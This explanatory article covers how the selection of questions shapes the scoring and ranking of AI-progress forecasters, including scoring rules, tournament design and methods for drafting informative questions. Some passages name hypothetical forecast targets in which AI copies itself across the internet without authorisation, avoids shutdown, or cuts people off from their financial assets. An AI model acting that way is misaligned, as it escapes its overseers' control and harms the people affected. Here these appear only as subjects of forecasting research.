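# Choosing which questions to score when judging forecasters of AI progress

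## Why the list of questions can decide who looks accurate

Forecasters of AI progress predict what AI will be able to do and when. Some are AI researchers, some are economists or policy analysts, and some are superforecasters, who earned that name through high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. They often disagree. One way to find out whom to believe is to ask them all the same questions, wait for the outcomes, and score each person's accuracy.

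The question set is the list of questions on which organisers score and compare forecasters. Changing it can reorder the ranking even if every forecaster reports honest probabilities and the scoring formula has no flaws.

### How a forecast gets its score

A forecasting question names an event and a deadline. For example, it might ask whether an AI system will reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Its resolution criteria are the rules for deciding the answer, such as how much time the system gets and whose marking counts. Each forecaster states a probability before the deadline and may revise it until then. The public forecasting site Metaculus counts each forecast in proportion to how long it stood, according to its *Scores FAQ*. After the deadline, someone applies the criteria and declares the answer, which is called resolution. The outcome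 of a yes/no question is recorded as 1 for yes and 0 for no.

Most forecast scoring uses one of two formulas. The meteorologist Glenn Brier published the first, the Brier score, in 1950. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, (p − y)², and lower is better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it does not, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

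The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The highest and best possible score is 0. It penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. In Metaculus' example, moving from 99% to 99.9% gains a forecaster 0.009 if the event occurs and loses 2.3 if it does not. A forecaster who gave 0% to something that happened would score minus infinity, which Metaculus avoids by accepting only probabilities from 0.1% to 99.9%.

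### Why honesty pays on a single question

Both formulas are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster does best, on average, by reporting the probability they believe. Many natural-looking rules don't have this property. For example, if the score were the probability given to the correct outcome, and the question were whether a fair die will show a six, a forecaster who honestly said 17% would score 0.72 on average. One who said 5% would score 0.80, so the rule rewards exaggeration.

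For the Brier score one line of algebra settles the matter. If a forecaster believes the probability is q but reports p, the score they should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term on the right does not contain p, so the forecaster's report cannot change it. The second term is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. An honest report is therefore the single best one, which makes the Brier score strictly proper. The logarithmic score, which *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) traces to a 1952 paper by Good, is also strictly proper. Plain accuracy is the share of questions on which a forecaster was on the right side of 50%. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) notes that such a rule is proper but not strictly proper, because it gives the same score to two forecasts on the same side of 50%.

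Even a forecaster who knows the exact probability q will average a score of q(1 − q), which is 0.25 for a coin flip and 0.0475 for a 5% event. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a list with 50 coin-flip questions and 50 questions about rare events, each with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but has no insight into the coin flips averages about 0.125. Another who has no insight into the rare events but lowers the coin-flip score from 0.25 to 0.15 averages about 0.1, which is better. The number of questions of each type therefore largely determines which of these skills the ranking rewards.

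The same term gives forecasters a reason to skip questions if they can choose which ones to answer. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) proved that someone whose average Brier score is p(1 − p) should skip every question with a probability between p and 1 − p. A forecaster with an average of 0.09 should therefore answer only questions with a probability under 10% or over 90%. On a question with a true probability of 30%, their expected Brier score would be 0.21, even if they knew that probability exactly.

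### Two forecasters and four lists

Suppose two forecasters answer questions about jumps in AI ability. Forecaster A doubts that jumps come quickly and always says 10%. Forecaster B has no idea and always says 50%.

A gives each jump a 10% chance, so A scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 when a jump happens and 0.1² = 0.01 when it doesn't. If a share f of the jumps on the list happens, A's mean score is 0.81f + 0.01(1 − f) = 0.01 + 0.8f. B gives each jump a 50% chance and so scores 0.25 either way. The two scores are equal when f = 0.30, so A has the better (lower) score if fewer than 30% of the jumps happen, and B does if more happen.

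Suppose that 100 jumps seemed possible at the start of the year and 20 of them happened. Four organisers each draw a question set from those 100.

| Question set | Questions | Jumps that happened | A's mean Brier score | B's mean Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every candidate jump | 100 | 20 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Routine non-events only | 40 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Only jumps that the organiser knows happened | 20 | 20 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
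| All 20 that happened, plus 30 that did not | 50 | 20 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

A and B each win on two of the four lists, though neither changed any forecasts. The fourth list is the most worrying because it looks balanced, but leaving out 50 dull questions was enough to reverse the result.

As the previous section showed, someone who gives every question the same probability p has a mean score of f(1 − f) + (p − f)², where f is the share of questions that resolve yes. Of two such forecasters, the one whose p is closer to f scores better. If one always says 10% and the other always says 50%, the tipping point is f = 30%, halfway between them. The logarithmic score moves it to about 27%, but the choice of questions can still decide who looks more accurate.

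All four lists use a proper rule, which protects honesty within a question: it makes the forecaster's real belief the best answer to that question. It has no bearing on which questions belong on the list. (If forecasters learn in advance that only events that happen will count, even the honesty goes, a trap that Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, analysed.)

In the example, the organiser could simply use all 100 questions, and A would deserve to win, since 10% is nearer to 20% than 50% is. But nobody can write down every jump that AI might make in a year, so the f of any real list depends partly on its writers' habits. Writers who ask about dramatic thresholds with short deadlines will get mostly noes. Those who draft questions from news reports tend to get more yeses because, as Paleka and colleagues note, the news seldom covers uninteresting things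 that failed to happen. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, used an automated system to produce 1,499 questions on many subjects, and 29.1% of them resolved yes. With that share of yeses, A and B would nearly tie, scoring about 0.24 and 0.25.

### The same effect in real comparisons

Many forecasters lean consistently high or low, so the choice of questions can decide who looks more accurate. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gathered forecasts from 169 superforecasters and domain experts. Of its 172 questions, 38 had resolved when the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared the two groups. On four AI benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems), the superforecasters had given the progress that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts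 24.6%. On climate technology, the experts' greater optimism made them less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Overall, the two groups were nearly equally accurate. The experts would very likely have come out ahead if only the AI benchmarks had been scored, and the superforecasters if only the hydrogen question had been.

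Luck can affect the results of a small tournament because real events play out only once. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, avoided this by having 24 AI models forecast events inside computer simulations. They paused a simulation, gave the models a written report on its state, and then replayed it 1,000 times from the same point with different random seeds. The share of replays in which an event occurred served as its true probability q. On most yes/no questions, the penalty for a forecast p was (p − q)², the part of the Brier score that a forecaster can control.

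In the strategy game FreeCiv, Lee and colleagues first drew 750 questions with true probabilities spread evenly between 5% and 95%. A constant forecast of 50% beat all 24 models. On another 300 questions, all with probabilities of 5% or less, a constant 5% also beat all 24. Yet when they pooled these questions with 50 near-certain ones, nine models did better than a constant 50%. The models' rankings also changed with the questions. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 ranked first on the rare events, which were scored with a logarithmic penalty, and 22nd on the mid-range questions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash ranked first on the mid-range questions and 18th on the rare events. Models that gave low probabilities on one set tended strongly to do so on the other, so their ranks changed even though their forecasting tendencies were consistent. The worlds were simulated, and the models saw only a partial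 report of each one. Still, Lee and colleagues picked questions by their true probability, without regard to any single outcome, so the reversals didn't depend on cherry-picking results.

Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration*, measured how much of the variation in scores comes from the questions. Seven AI models answered 40 questions from the prediction market Manifold. Differences between questions accounted for 85.2% of the variation in Brier scores, and differences between models accounted for 0.5%. On two other sets of 40 questions, the questions' share was smaller (77% and 61%) but still far above the models' share. Jenkins and Cardei acknowledge that seven models are too few to estimate the models' share precisely. Question difficulty cancels out in a comparison of the models if all seven answer the same 40 questions. If they answer different ones,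 differences in their raw average scores mostly reflect which questions each model answered.

The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* discusses an annual AI forecasting survey that had 413 entrants for 2025. Three of the project's staff placed 10th, 16th and 41st. They did especially well on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark where progress was faster than the average forecast, and on public attention to AI, which grew more slowly than forecasters expected. They did worst on benchmarks of coding and AI research work, where they predicted more progress than occurred. In a ranking of this size, one extra coding question could plausibly have moved them down several places.

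### What a baseline adds

A raw score of 0.17 means little by itself, so organisers usually compare it with the score of a baseline forecast, a simple rule that a skilled forecaster should beat. The simplest baseline is chance. Metaculus sets it at 50% for every yes/no question, which amounts to comparing people with forecaster B. Better baselines use a little knowledge. A "no change" baseline assumes that things stay as they are, a trend baseline extends the recent line, and a base rate is the frequency of similar events elsewhere.

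Comparing forecasters with a baseline does not remove the effect of the question list, however. Against chance, A's score is 32% better on the full set of 100 jumps and 32% worse on the set of 50. This percentage is a skill score, which *Forecasting* (2020) lists among the commonly used rules that are not proper. How hard a baseline is to beat also depends on the questions. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat either "no change" or a simple trend, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not occur or quantities that move slowly. In FreeCiv, where most quantities grew strongly after the pause, "no change" did worse than all 24 models. When forecasters lose to "no change", the result therefore reflects both their forecasting and how much changed in the things they were asked about.

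### Surprises on the list and off it

AI progress has surprised forecasters in two ways, and a score can register only one of them.

Forecasters score badly on a listed question when the outcome is one they thought unlikely. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%. Scored as a yes/no question, those forecasts would earn Brier scores of about 0.95 and 0.84, both poor, though the experts' is slightly better. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports a similar result from a forecasting experiment that Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which performance on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, was far out in the tail of what both AI experts and superforecasters expected.

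An unlisted development is an important event that no question in the set asked about. Because nobody gave it a probability, it doesn't affect the score of either a forecaster who never imagined it or one who had warned of it for years. Paleka and colleagues give an unintended example. To show how later events leak into search engines, they searched for "wuhan" with results restricted to before December 2018, and the Wuhan Institute of Virology came up prominently. Few people writing forecasting questions in 2018 would have thought to ask about it. An organiser who tries to fix this by adding the missing question afterwards adds only events that happened, which is how the third list in the table came about.

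How much of this an organiser can prevent depends on who picks the questions and who decides the answers. There are three main arrangements. In a forecasting tournament, organisers publish questions and rank entrants by score as the answers come in. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, sponsored one from 2011 to 2015. In an expert survey, researchers give the same questionnaire to people chosen for their knowledge. One example is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* describes as a recurring survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. A resolution council is a group of judges, named in advance, who decide answers that written criteria cannot settle. One draft question in *Long list of AI questions* asks forecasters to predict such a council's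 best estimate of the computation used in the largest training run.

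## Drafting questions and testing whether they are worth asking

Organisers may use forecasting questions to rank forecasters, test rival views of AI, or inform a decision. A question that serves one of these purposes well can be useless for another.

Ranking people takes many questions that resolve soon and reward skill. Bosse and colleagues rule out questions about the roll of a die. They also rule out whether a company's share price will pass some level by some date, since nobody should expect to beat an efficient market consistently. They prefer questions with unrelated outcomes, because otherwise one lucky guess can improve a forecaster's score on many questions. Even then, the list has to be long. Suppose every event has a true probability of 70%, and one forecaster says 70% while another says 60%. The second forecaster's Brier score will be worse by 0.01 on average, but chance typically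 shifts the difference on a single question by about 0.09. It takes roughly 340 unrelated questions before the average gap is twice its standard error, a common threshold for telling a real difference from luck.

Testing rival views can take far fewer questions if the views imply different answers. If both camps give an event a 90% chance, its outcome is not evidence for one camp over the other.

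Decision-makers need questions that bear on their choices, and those are often the hardest to resolve. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) describe this trade-off between rigor and relevance in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. Questions that resolve quickly and cleanly may provide little information about long-run dangers, while obviously important questions may take decades to resolve. They recommend a mix of both kinds.

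*AI safety forecasting questions*, a long list that the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2023, shows the trade-off in practice. Its compilers rated each question's importance from one to three stars and sorted the three-star questions by use. They thought a question about the computing power per dollar of NVIDIA's best chip in 2025 would suit a tournament, while one about the year in which AI generates at least 15% of the designs patented in the US needed research and data gathering. They also gave three stars to a question about the risk of human extinction from the first training run ten times the size of GPT-4's, but marked it as probably unresolvable. They admit that the boundary is fairly arbitrary, since Manifold accepts much looser questions than Metaculus does.

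### Faults in draft questions

In 2019 a group that had been writing AI questions for Metaculus released a free database of 76 of them and described the mistakes they had learned to look for.

The first is ambiguity. "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) has no agreed meaning, so two forecasters can give different probabilities to the same sentence without disagreeing about the future. The conditions a question assumes can be ambiguous too. One question on the Open Philanthropy list concerns the chance that the first model trained with ten times GPT-4's computation will send unauthorised copies of itself across the internet, which depends on how much safety work and regulation exist by then. The compilers considered telling forecasters to assume the median scenario, but each forecaster has a different one in mind. Averaging over all scenarios is better defined but harder to do.

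A question is underspecified when its criteria don't cover an outcome that could well happen. Suppose a question resolves yes if a reputable journal article finds that commercial speech recognition makes fewer errors than people do. An article might find that the software makes fewer errors on recordings of office meetings but more almost everywhere else, and the criteria wouldn't determine how the question resolves.

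Spurious resolution is the opposite problem, in which the criteria give a clear answer that doesn't reflect what the question was meant to measure. A question about whether a government will nationalise an AI lab could resolve yes because the state rescued a carmaker with a self-driving research division. Benchmarks carry a similar risk. According to the 2023 list, a model may score well because the test questions were in its training data, in which case the score is little evidence of how well it reasons.

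Some questions have a trivial pathway, meaning the outcome depends mostly on something other than what the writer cares about. For example, a question about when a program will play the video game Angry Birds better than any human seems to be about physical reasoning, but the answer depended mostly on whether any capable team would try. Few researchers entered the annual competition, and results got worse over some years.

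Other drafts ask about an uninteresting range. Asking whether the world will invest less than $100 trillion in AI research in 2021 doesn't distinguish between forecasters, since everyone can safely say 99.9%. Thresholds between about $30 billion and $1 trillion would have been informative. A threshold can also be too strict. The date when AI can do 100% of jobs may depend on a few odd occupations, so it could fall long after the date for 99.999%. Asking about several thresholds at once is an easy fix, and the 2023 list does this for a test of abstract reasoning, at 60%, 80%, 90% and 100% of the maximum score.

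Finally, on some questions the best-scoring answer is not the honest one. A forecast on whether the world will end this year can only be scored if it doesn't end. The Brier score is then p², where p is the probability given to "yes", so forecasters do best by reporting the lowest probability the platform allows, whatever they believe. The scoring rule is still proper, but that only makes honesty the best strategy when both outcomes can be scored. Questions about human extinction caused by AI have the same problem.

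Careful criteria can fix several of these faults at once. One question in the 2019 database asked whether a neural network would score at least 70% on a high-school mathematics exam by 2021. It could resolve yes through a credible report of that score on a test suite from DeepMind, Google's AI lab. It could also resolve yes if a council of experts judged it 95% likely that a competent lab could build such a model, or that a result on another benchmark was equally impressive. With those extra routes, the answer doesn't depend on whether anyone ran one particular test. They don't help if the model has merely become good at the benchmark, and the database's writers said they had no reliable remedy for that.

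### Calculating the value of information

Much of the debate about AI risk is about extinction by 2100, which is too distant to score and impossible to score honestly. Question writers therefore look for earlier events that are relevant to it. Value of information measures how much a forecaster expects the answer to one question to change their forecast of a larger one.

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, calculate it from three probabilities that the forecaster states. These are P(U), the chance of the larger event; P(c), the chance of the nearer event; and P(U|c), the chance of U if c happens. For example, they might be 10%, 50% and 15%.

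The three numbers determine a fourth, the chance of U if c does not happen, because the two possible future forecasts must average out to the present one:

P(U) = P(c) × P(U|c) + P(not c) × P(U|not c)

Here P(U|not c) comes to 5%. The next step is to measure how far each answer would move the forecaster. For a move from probability b to probability a, the measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

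D(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b))

This is the improvement in logarithmic score that the forecaster expects from reporting a, their new belief, instead of b, their old one. Moving from 10% to 15% gives 0.0122, and moving from 10% to 5% gives 0.0167. Value of information weights the two by how likely each answer is:

VOI = P(c) × D(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U|not c), P(U))

In this case it is about 0.0145. The number means little alone, because someone whose forecast is already near 0% or 100% has little left to learn. McCaslin and colleagues therefore divide it by the most that any question could be worth to that person, which is the value of learning U itself:

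−P(U) ln P(U) − (1 − P(U)) ln(1 − P(U))

For a forecast of 10% this maximum is 0.325, so answering the question resolves about 4.5% of the forecaster's uncertainty. The share is small, although the answer would leave the risk at either 5% or 15%, because even a large change in a probability leaves most of the uncertainty in place.

| Example | Larger event, now | Nearer event | Larger event, if the nearer one happens | Share of uncertainty resolved |
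|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds, moderate change | 10% | 50% | 15% | 4.5% |
| Nearer event is irrelevant | 3% | 15% | 3% | 0% |
| Dramatic but almost impossible | 10% | 0.001% | 90% | 0.005% |
| Unlikely, with a hundredfold change | 0.1% | 0.5% | 10% | 25% |

The second row is a real answer about cyberattacks from the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, a public data set of forecasts on AI risk. The third uses invented numbers to illustrate a point that Karger and colleagues make with the example of a nuclear attack on Tokyo. Such an attack would transform anyone's view of the risk of nuclear extinction, but its prior probability is minuscule. Naval skirmishes are much likelier but would barely change that view. Good questions lie between the two. The fourth row is one superforecaster's answer in the study by McCaslin and colleagues.

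Karger and colleagues proposed a different measure for a panel of forecasters, the Evidence Ratio. It is the gap between the panel's average forecast if event A happens and its average if A does not, divided by how much the panel members disagree within each case (plus a small constant). In their illustration, the panel gives very fast economic growth by 2045 a 45% chance if AI becomes strong at software engineering by 2030, and 10% if it does not. If the forecasts in each case had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the ratio would be about 3.5. For a question about whether the Red Sox will win the World Series, it would be about zero. The ratio is higher for questions whose answers would bring the panel together. Unlike value of information, it does not depend on how likely A is, so Karger and colleagues add a separate warning about events like the Tokyo attack.

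Both measures rely on people predicting how they would change their minds. *CruxBench* (2026) instead uses changes that took place. AI models write yes/no questions meant to resolve before a larger question does, and the benchmark takes forecasts on the larger question from a forecasting platform just before and just after each smaller question resolves. Only one of the two answers ever happens, so a single pair of forecasts shows how the forecast moved after that answer, not how it would have moved after the other. If an answer becomes obvious before the official date, the earlier forecast will already reflect it, so the question may look less informative than it was.

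### Asking experts what would change their minds

McCaslin and colleagues tested whether structured interviews produce better questions than forecasting platforms do. They interviewed 21 experts, most of whom worked on AI risk, and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. Interviewees first gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They then named events, each at least 10% likely, that would raise it a lot, picked the best one, and said what their forecast would be if it happened. Interviewees repeated this for later dates, often 2030, 2050 and 2070. The interviewers offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions.

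The three interviewers and five colleagues then turned the answers into 75 questions with full resolution criteria. For example, one interviewee described a "warning shot" in which AI takes away many people's control over their own affairs. The question based on this resolves yes if, by 2030, AI systems in one country do any of several listed things, such as cutting off at least 1% of the population from their financial assets for a year. The writers also adjusted thresholds so that neither answer would be nearly certain.

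Eight superforecasters spent about a minute judging each of the 75 questions, then about 20 minutes on each question on a shortlist. They gave full ratings to 13 of the interview questions and to 10 popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative about extinction (p = .025, meaning a gap this large would arise by chance about once in 40 times if there were no real difference). Among questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, the ratio was eleven, but the result was not statistically significant (p = .10).

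The comparison favoured the interviews from the start, because the platforms' users had not been trying to write questions about extinction. It also rests on very few people. The warning-shot question had the highest average of any 2030 question, at 3.55% of the maximum, but most of that came from one superforecaster, the person in the last row of the table, for whom the question resolved 25% of the uncertainty. The other seven averaged about 0.5%. No two of the main survey's questions differed significantly after a correction for multiple comparisons.

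The raters' beliefs were also unstable. By a follow-up survey in 2024, before any of the 2030 questions had reached its deadline, two of the superforecasters had roughly quadrupled their estimates of extinction risk, one of them from 1% to 4.2%. Those shifts were larger than most of the updates the questions were supposed to cause. Many raters also struggled at first to give consistent answers, implying that extinction from AI together with some nearer event was more likely than extinction from AI alone, which is impossible.

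The value of a question also depends on who is asked. McCaslin and colleagues surveyed 11 experts who were worried about AI risk, though only four to six of them answered any one question. The question of whether the world will still lack an aligned AGI in 2070 scored highest among these experts, at 14.7% of the maximum, but 0.4% among the superforecasters. An organiser who chooses questions by their value to one camp will build a list around that camp's uncertainties. The study is decent evidence that asking people what would change their minds finds questions that selecting by popularity on a platform misses. The ninefold figure could easily be different with another eight raters.

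### When no near question separates the camps

The Forecasting Research Institute also looked for questions that would narrow a disagreement. In April and May 2023 it brought together 22 people in an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find the source of their dispute. Eleven were skeptics of AI risk, made up of nine superforecasters and two domain experts, and the other 11 were experts concerned about it. Over eight weeks they read, argued and searched for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would shift their estimates of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The median skeptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

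The skeptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. One of the best near-term questions was whether METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Based on the participants' forecasts, learning the answer would on average close 1.2 percentage points of the 22.7-point gap between the median pair, or about 5%.

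Such questions are scarce for a mathematical reason. Each person's possible future forecasts, weighted by the probability they give each one, must average out to their present forecast. An answer can therefore be expected to bring two camps closer only if they disagree about how likely the event in the question is. Suppose the concerned camp gives the catastrophe a 20% chance and thinks a warning sign is 80% likely by 2030. Seeing the sign would raise their forecast to 24%, and not seeing it would cut it to 4%. Skeptics who think the sign is only 10% likely would then expect the concerned camp to drop to 4%, which would shrink the gap sharply.

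The institute found few disagreements like that about 2030. The camps even agreed on much of the longer run, and both gave about a 90% chance that AI will outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. They disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. Scores on 2030 questions may therefore show who forecasts AI well over several years, without showing who is right about the catastrophe. The institute left open how much a good record on the 2030 questions should count in favor of a forecaster's view of the catastrophe.

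### Questions written by AI models

Interviews and expert question writers are expensive. Bosse and colleagues used AI agents to write and check questions instead. They started from 2,500 texts, mostly recent news articles, with the rest explaining revenue forecasts for large US companies. Agents with web access proposed up to seven draft questions per text and added resolution criteria. Other agents then checked each draft for quality, ambiguity and whether an AI system could resolve it. Of 14,073 drafts, 1,499 (about one in nine) survived the checks and the removal of duplicates.

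Three copies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro later searched the web for the answers, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 broke ties on the 131 questions where they disagreed. To check the results, a human forecaster carefully resolved 100 randomly chosen questions. Three needed annulment, and the automated system had got four wrong. Bosse and colleagues estimate that 3.9% of all questions need annulment and that the system resolves about 95% correctly. These estimates are slightly worse than the raw counts suggest because the calculation adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each sample, a standard precaution with small numbers. The annulment estimate, for example, is (3 + 1)/102 = 3.9%.

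They compare their annulment rate with Metaculus's, which is about 8%. But they checked only 100 questions, so the plausible range is 1.1% to 8.4%, and the true rate could be no better than Metaculus's. Outside forecasters judged the questions more harshly. Of the 149 they read, they rejected 12 (8.1%) as ambiguous or flawed and found another 25 trivial or uninteresting. Newer and larger models did earn better Brier scores, from 0.179 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.134 for Gemini 3 Pro, as expected if the questions reward skill. Checking an answer by hand took 13 minutes on average, so automation makes it practical to build question sets large enough for ranking.

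It is less clear whether such questions can cover developments that people don't already anticipate. The 1,499 questions fell into 12 topics, none of which was AI, and Bosse and colleagues acknowledge that starting from news favours current affairs over science and technology. News articles mostly lead to questions about the next step in an ongoing story. One common type asked whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months, and the answer was almost always no.

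Questions written from articles about later events have a different problem. Paleka and colleagues point out that they can be so detailed that any sensible forecaster would say no, but a forecaster who knew they came from news reports could reasonably guess yes. Adding altered versions with the opposite answer only partly fixes this. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a method that uses short-answer questions instead of yes-or-no ones and takes articles from fixed monthly archives so that later edits cannot leak in. Each question still starts from something a news outlet thought worth reporting.

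Research plans are another source of questions. For *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026), Claude Opus 5 drafted questions from the plans that economists had registered before 39 studies, and GPT-6 Astra reviewed the questions. Neither model received the finished papers, so the results could not influence the choice of questions. The method produced 14,103 questions, about 360 per study, though questions about the same experiment are unlikely to be independent. The questions are also limited to what the researchers planned to measure.

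Experts do seem to think of things that platforms miss. A member of the conditional trees team compared 31 of the interviewees' ideas about AI alignment with existing platform questions and found only two mostly or fully covered, though this was one person's judgment. The interviews were also limited, because interviewees could only propose events that were at least 10% likely. The superforecaster who found the warning-shot question so informative gave the event a 0.5% chance, so they could not have proposed it under that rule.

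## How forecasting tournaments choose their questions

Even when a tournament has enough well-drafted questions, its organisers must choose which ones entrants will answer, and that choice affects the ranking. The organisers of four well-known forecasting efforts chose in different ways.

| Effort | Who chose the questions | What they looked for | Questions with a known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
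| US intelligence tournament, 2011–2015 | The sponsor, IARPA | World events that would resolve soon and clearly | About 500 |
| Metaculus | Users and staff, continuously | Anything of interest that passes review | 64 yes/no and 88 numerical questions on AI, when Metaculus reviewed its record |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), 2022 | The Forecasting Research Institute | Threats to humanity, with deadlines from 2024 to 2100 | 38 of 172 by mid-2025 |
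| AI Digest survey, 2025 | The organisers | Signs of the AI developments they thought most important | 10 of 11 |

### Questions set by the sponsor

IARPA put its questions to rival research teams, each with its own forecasters, and ranked the teams by Brier score. The psychologist Philip Tetlock co-led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. Tetlock (2015) recalled in *Edge Master Class 2015* that IARPA thought it would be ambitious to beat the plain average of the crowd's forecasts by 20% in the first year and by 50% in the fourth. His team passed the fourth-year target in the first year.

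Letting the sponsor choose the questions kept competitors from tilting the list toward what they knew. All the teams answered the same questions, and IARPA measured them against the crowd, so a run of hard questions hurt everyone.

Early forecasting tournaments covered a narrow range of questions. Karger and colleagues call them the first generation of such tournaments, good at tracking the probability of short-run events that anyone can verify.

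A verifiable question can also differ from the question people care about. IARPA's forecasters had to predict whether French or Swiss investigators would find polonium in the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. According to Tetlock, some people with strong views treated this as a question about whether Israel had killed him, and answered no. The best superforecasters saw that polonium could have got there in several ways and leaned toward yes, and the investigators did find it.

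IARPA's choice of questions affected later studies because it helped determine who became a superforecaster. Superforecasters could forecast 400 days ahead about as well as ordinary entrants could 80 days ahead, but on short-run questions about world affairs. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the XPT's AI forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute, notes that there is limited evidence that their accuracy extends to technical subjects like AI. Later studies that compare superforecasters with AI experts are using a group selected partly for its accuracy on older questions, few of which were about AI.

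### An open platform and the label "AI"

People add questions to Metaculus all the time, so nobody decides at the start which ones make up the AI question set. Someone has to decide that later, when evaluating the platform's record.

In an early analysis of that record, the Metaculus community had a Brier score of 0.237 on yes/no questions about AI. Since anyone can get 0.25 by always saying 50%, critics called the forecasts "near chance". Metaculus replied that the analysis covered only a small subset. Its staff took every resolved question in any of four AI categories, for a total of 64 yes/no questions and 10,497 forecasts. The community scored 0.207 on these.

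The gap more than triples the community's margin over a coin flip, from 0.013 to 0.043. A subset doesn't have to be very odd to produce such a gap. For example, if the subset had held 20 of the 64 questions, the other 44 would have averaged 0.193.

Whether 0.207 is a good score depends on how hard the questions were. Even someone who knew the exact odds would average worse than that on questions with a true probability between 30% and 70%. Metaculus simulated the outcomes of the 64 questions, assuming the community's probabilities were exactly right, and the score was still worse than 0.207 in nearly a quarter of the simulations. The record is therefore consistent with a well-calibrated crowd facing hard questions, but 64 questions are too few to rule out a somewhat worse crowd.

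The form of the questions mattered as much as their subject. On a numerical question, such as the date of some milestone, forecasters assign a probability to each part of a range of possible values. Metaculus scored these forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score, which is the average Brier score over every yes/no question of the form "will the value be below x?". The community scored 0.096, which is 44% better than the 0.172 that an uninformed forecaster would get by spreading probability evenly over the whole range. On the yes/no questions, the community did 17% better than an uninformed forecast.

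The two forms rank Metaculus's own methods differently. The Community Prediction is a median of users' forecasts that gives more weight to recent ones. The Metaculus Prediction gives more weight to users with good records, then moves the combined forecast toward 0% or 100% because crowds tend to be underconfident.

| Method | Yes/no questions (Brier) | Numerical questions (continuous ranked probability score) |
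|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Uninformed forecast | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The more elaborate method performs better on the first kind of question and slightly worse on the second. One of the analysis's writers explained that on the worst numerical questions the community was already overconfident, and pushing its forecasts toward the extremes made the overconfidence worse.

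The four categories include questions about company strategy, export bans, AI laws, funding for AI labs and the popularity of research fields, as well as what AI systems can do. Metaculus acknowledges that a good record over this mixture does not guarantee accuracy on any particular AI question, and that the best set of questions for judging a record remains unsettled. Metaculus was also evaluating its own record. Still, a question's category label does not depend on how well anyone forecast it, so selecting questions by label leaves less room to favor particular results than selecting them by hand.

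### A list about catastrophe

For the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute chose the kind of question IARPA had avoided. Many of its 172 questions concerned human extinction or the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity, with deadlines in 2030, 2050 and 2100. From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts first worked on these alone and then argued about them in teams. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's forecasts.

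Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 yet, so for years after 2030 the institute used reciprocal scoring. Entrants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and the institute scored them on how accurate those predictions were. The superforecasters scored better than the experts, but Hadshar found that this was because they were better at predicting each other, while the two groups were equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small circle who have discussed forecasts with one another for years. High scorers in both groups also gave lower estimates of catastrophe, so anyone who trusted the method would be less worried. Nobody knows whether, for forecasts this long, the method rewards accuracy or familiarity with other forecasters.

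Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the 38 questions that had outcomes by mid-2025. Choosing questions by date protects the comparison from selection on outcomes. The questions covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of entrants was 0.18 standard deviations, which is small and not statistically significant.

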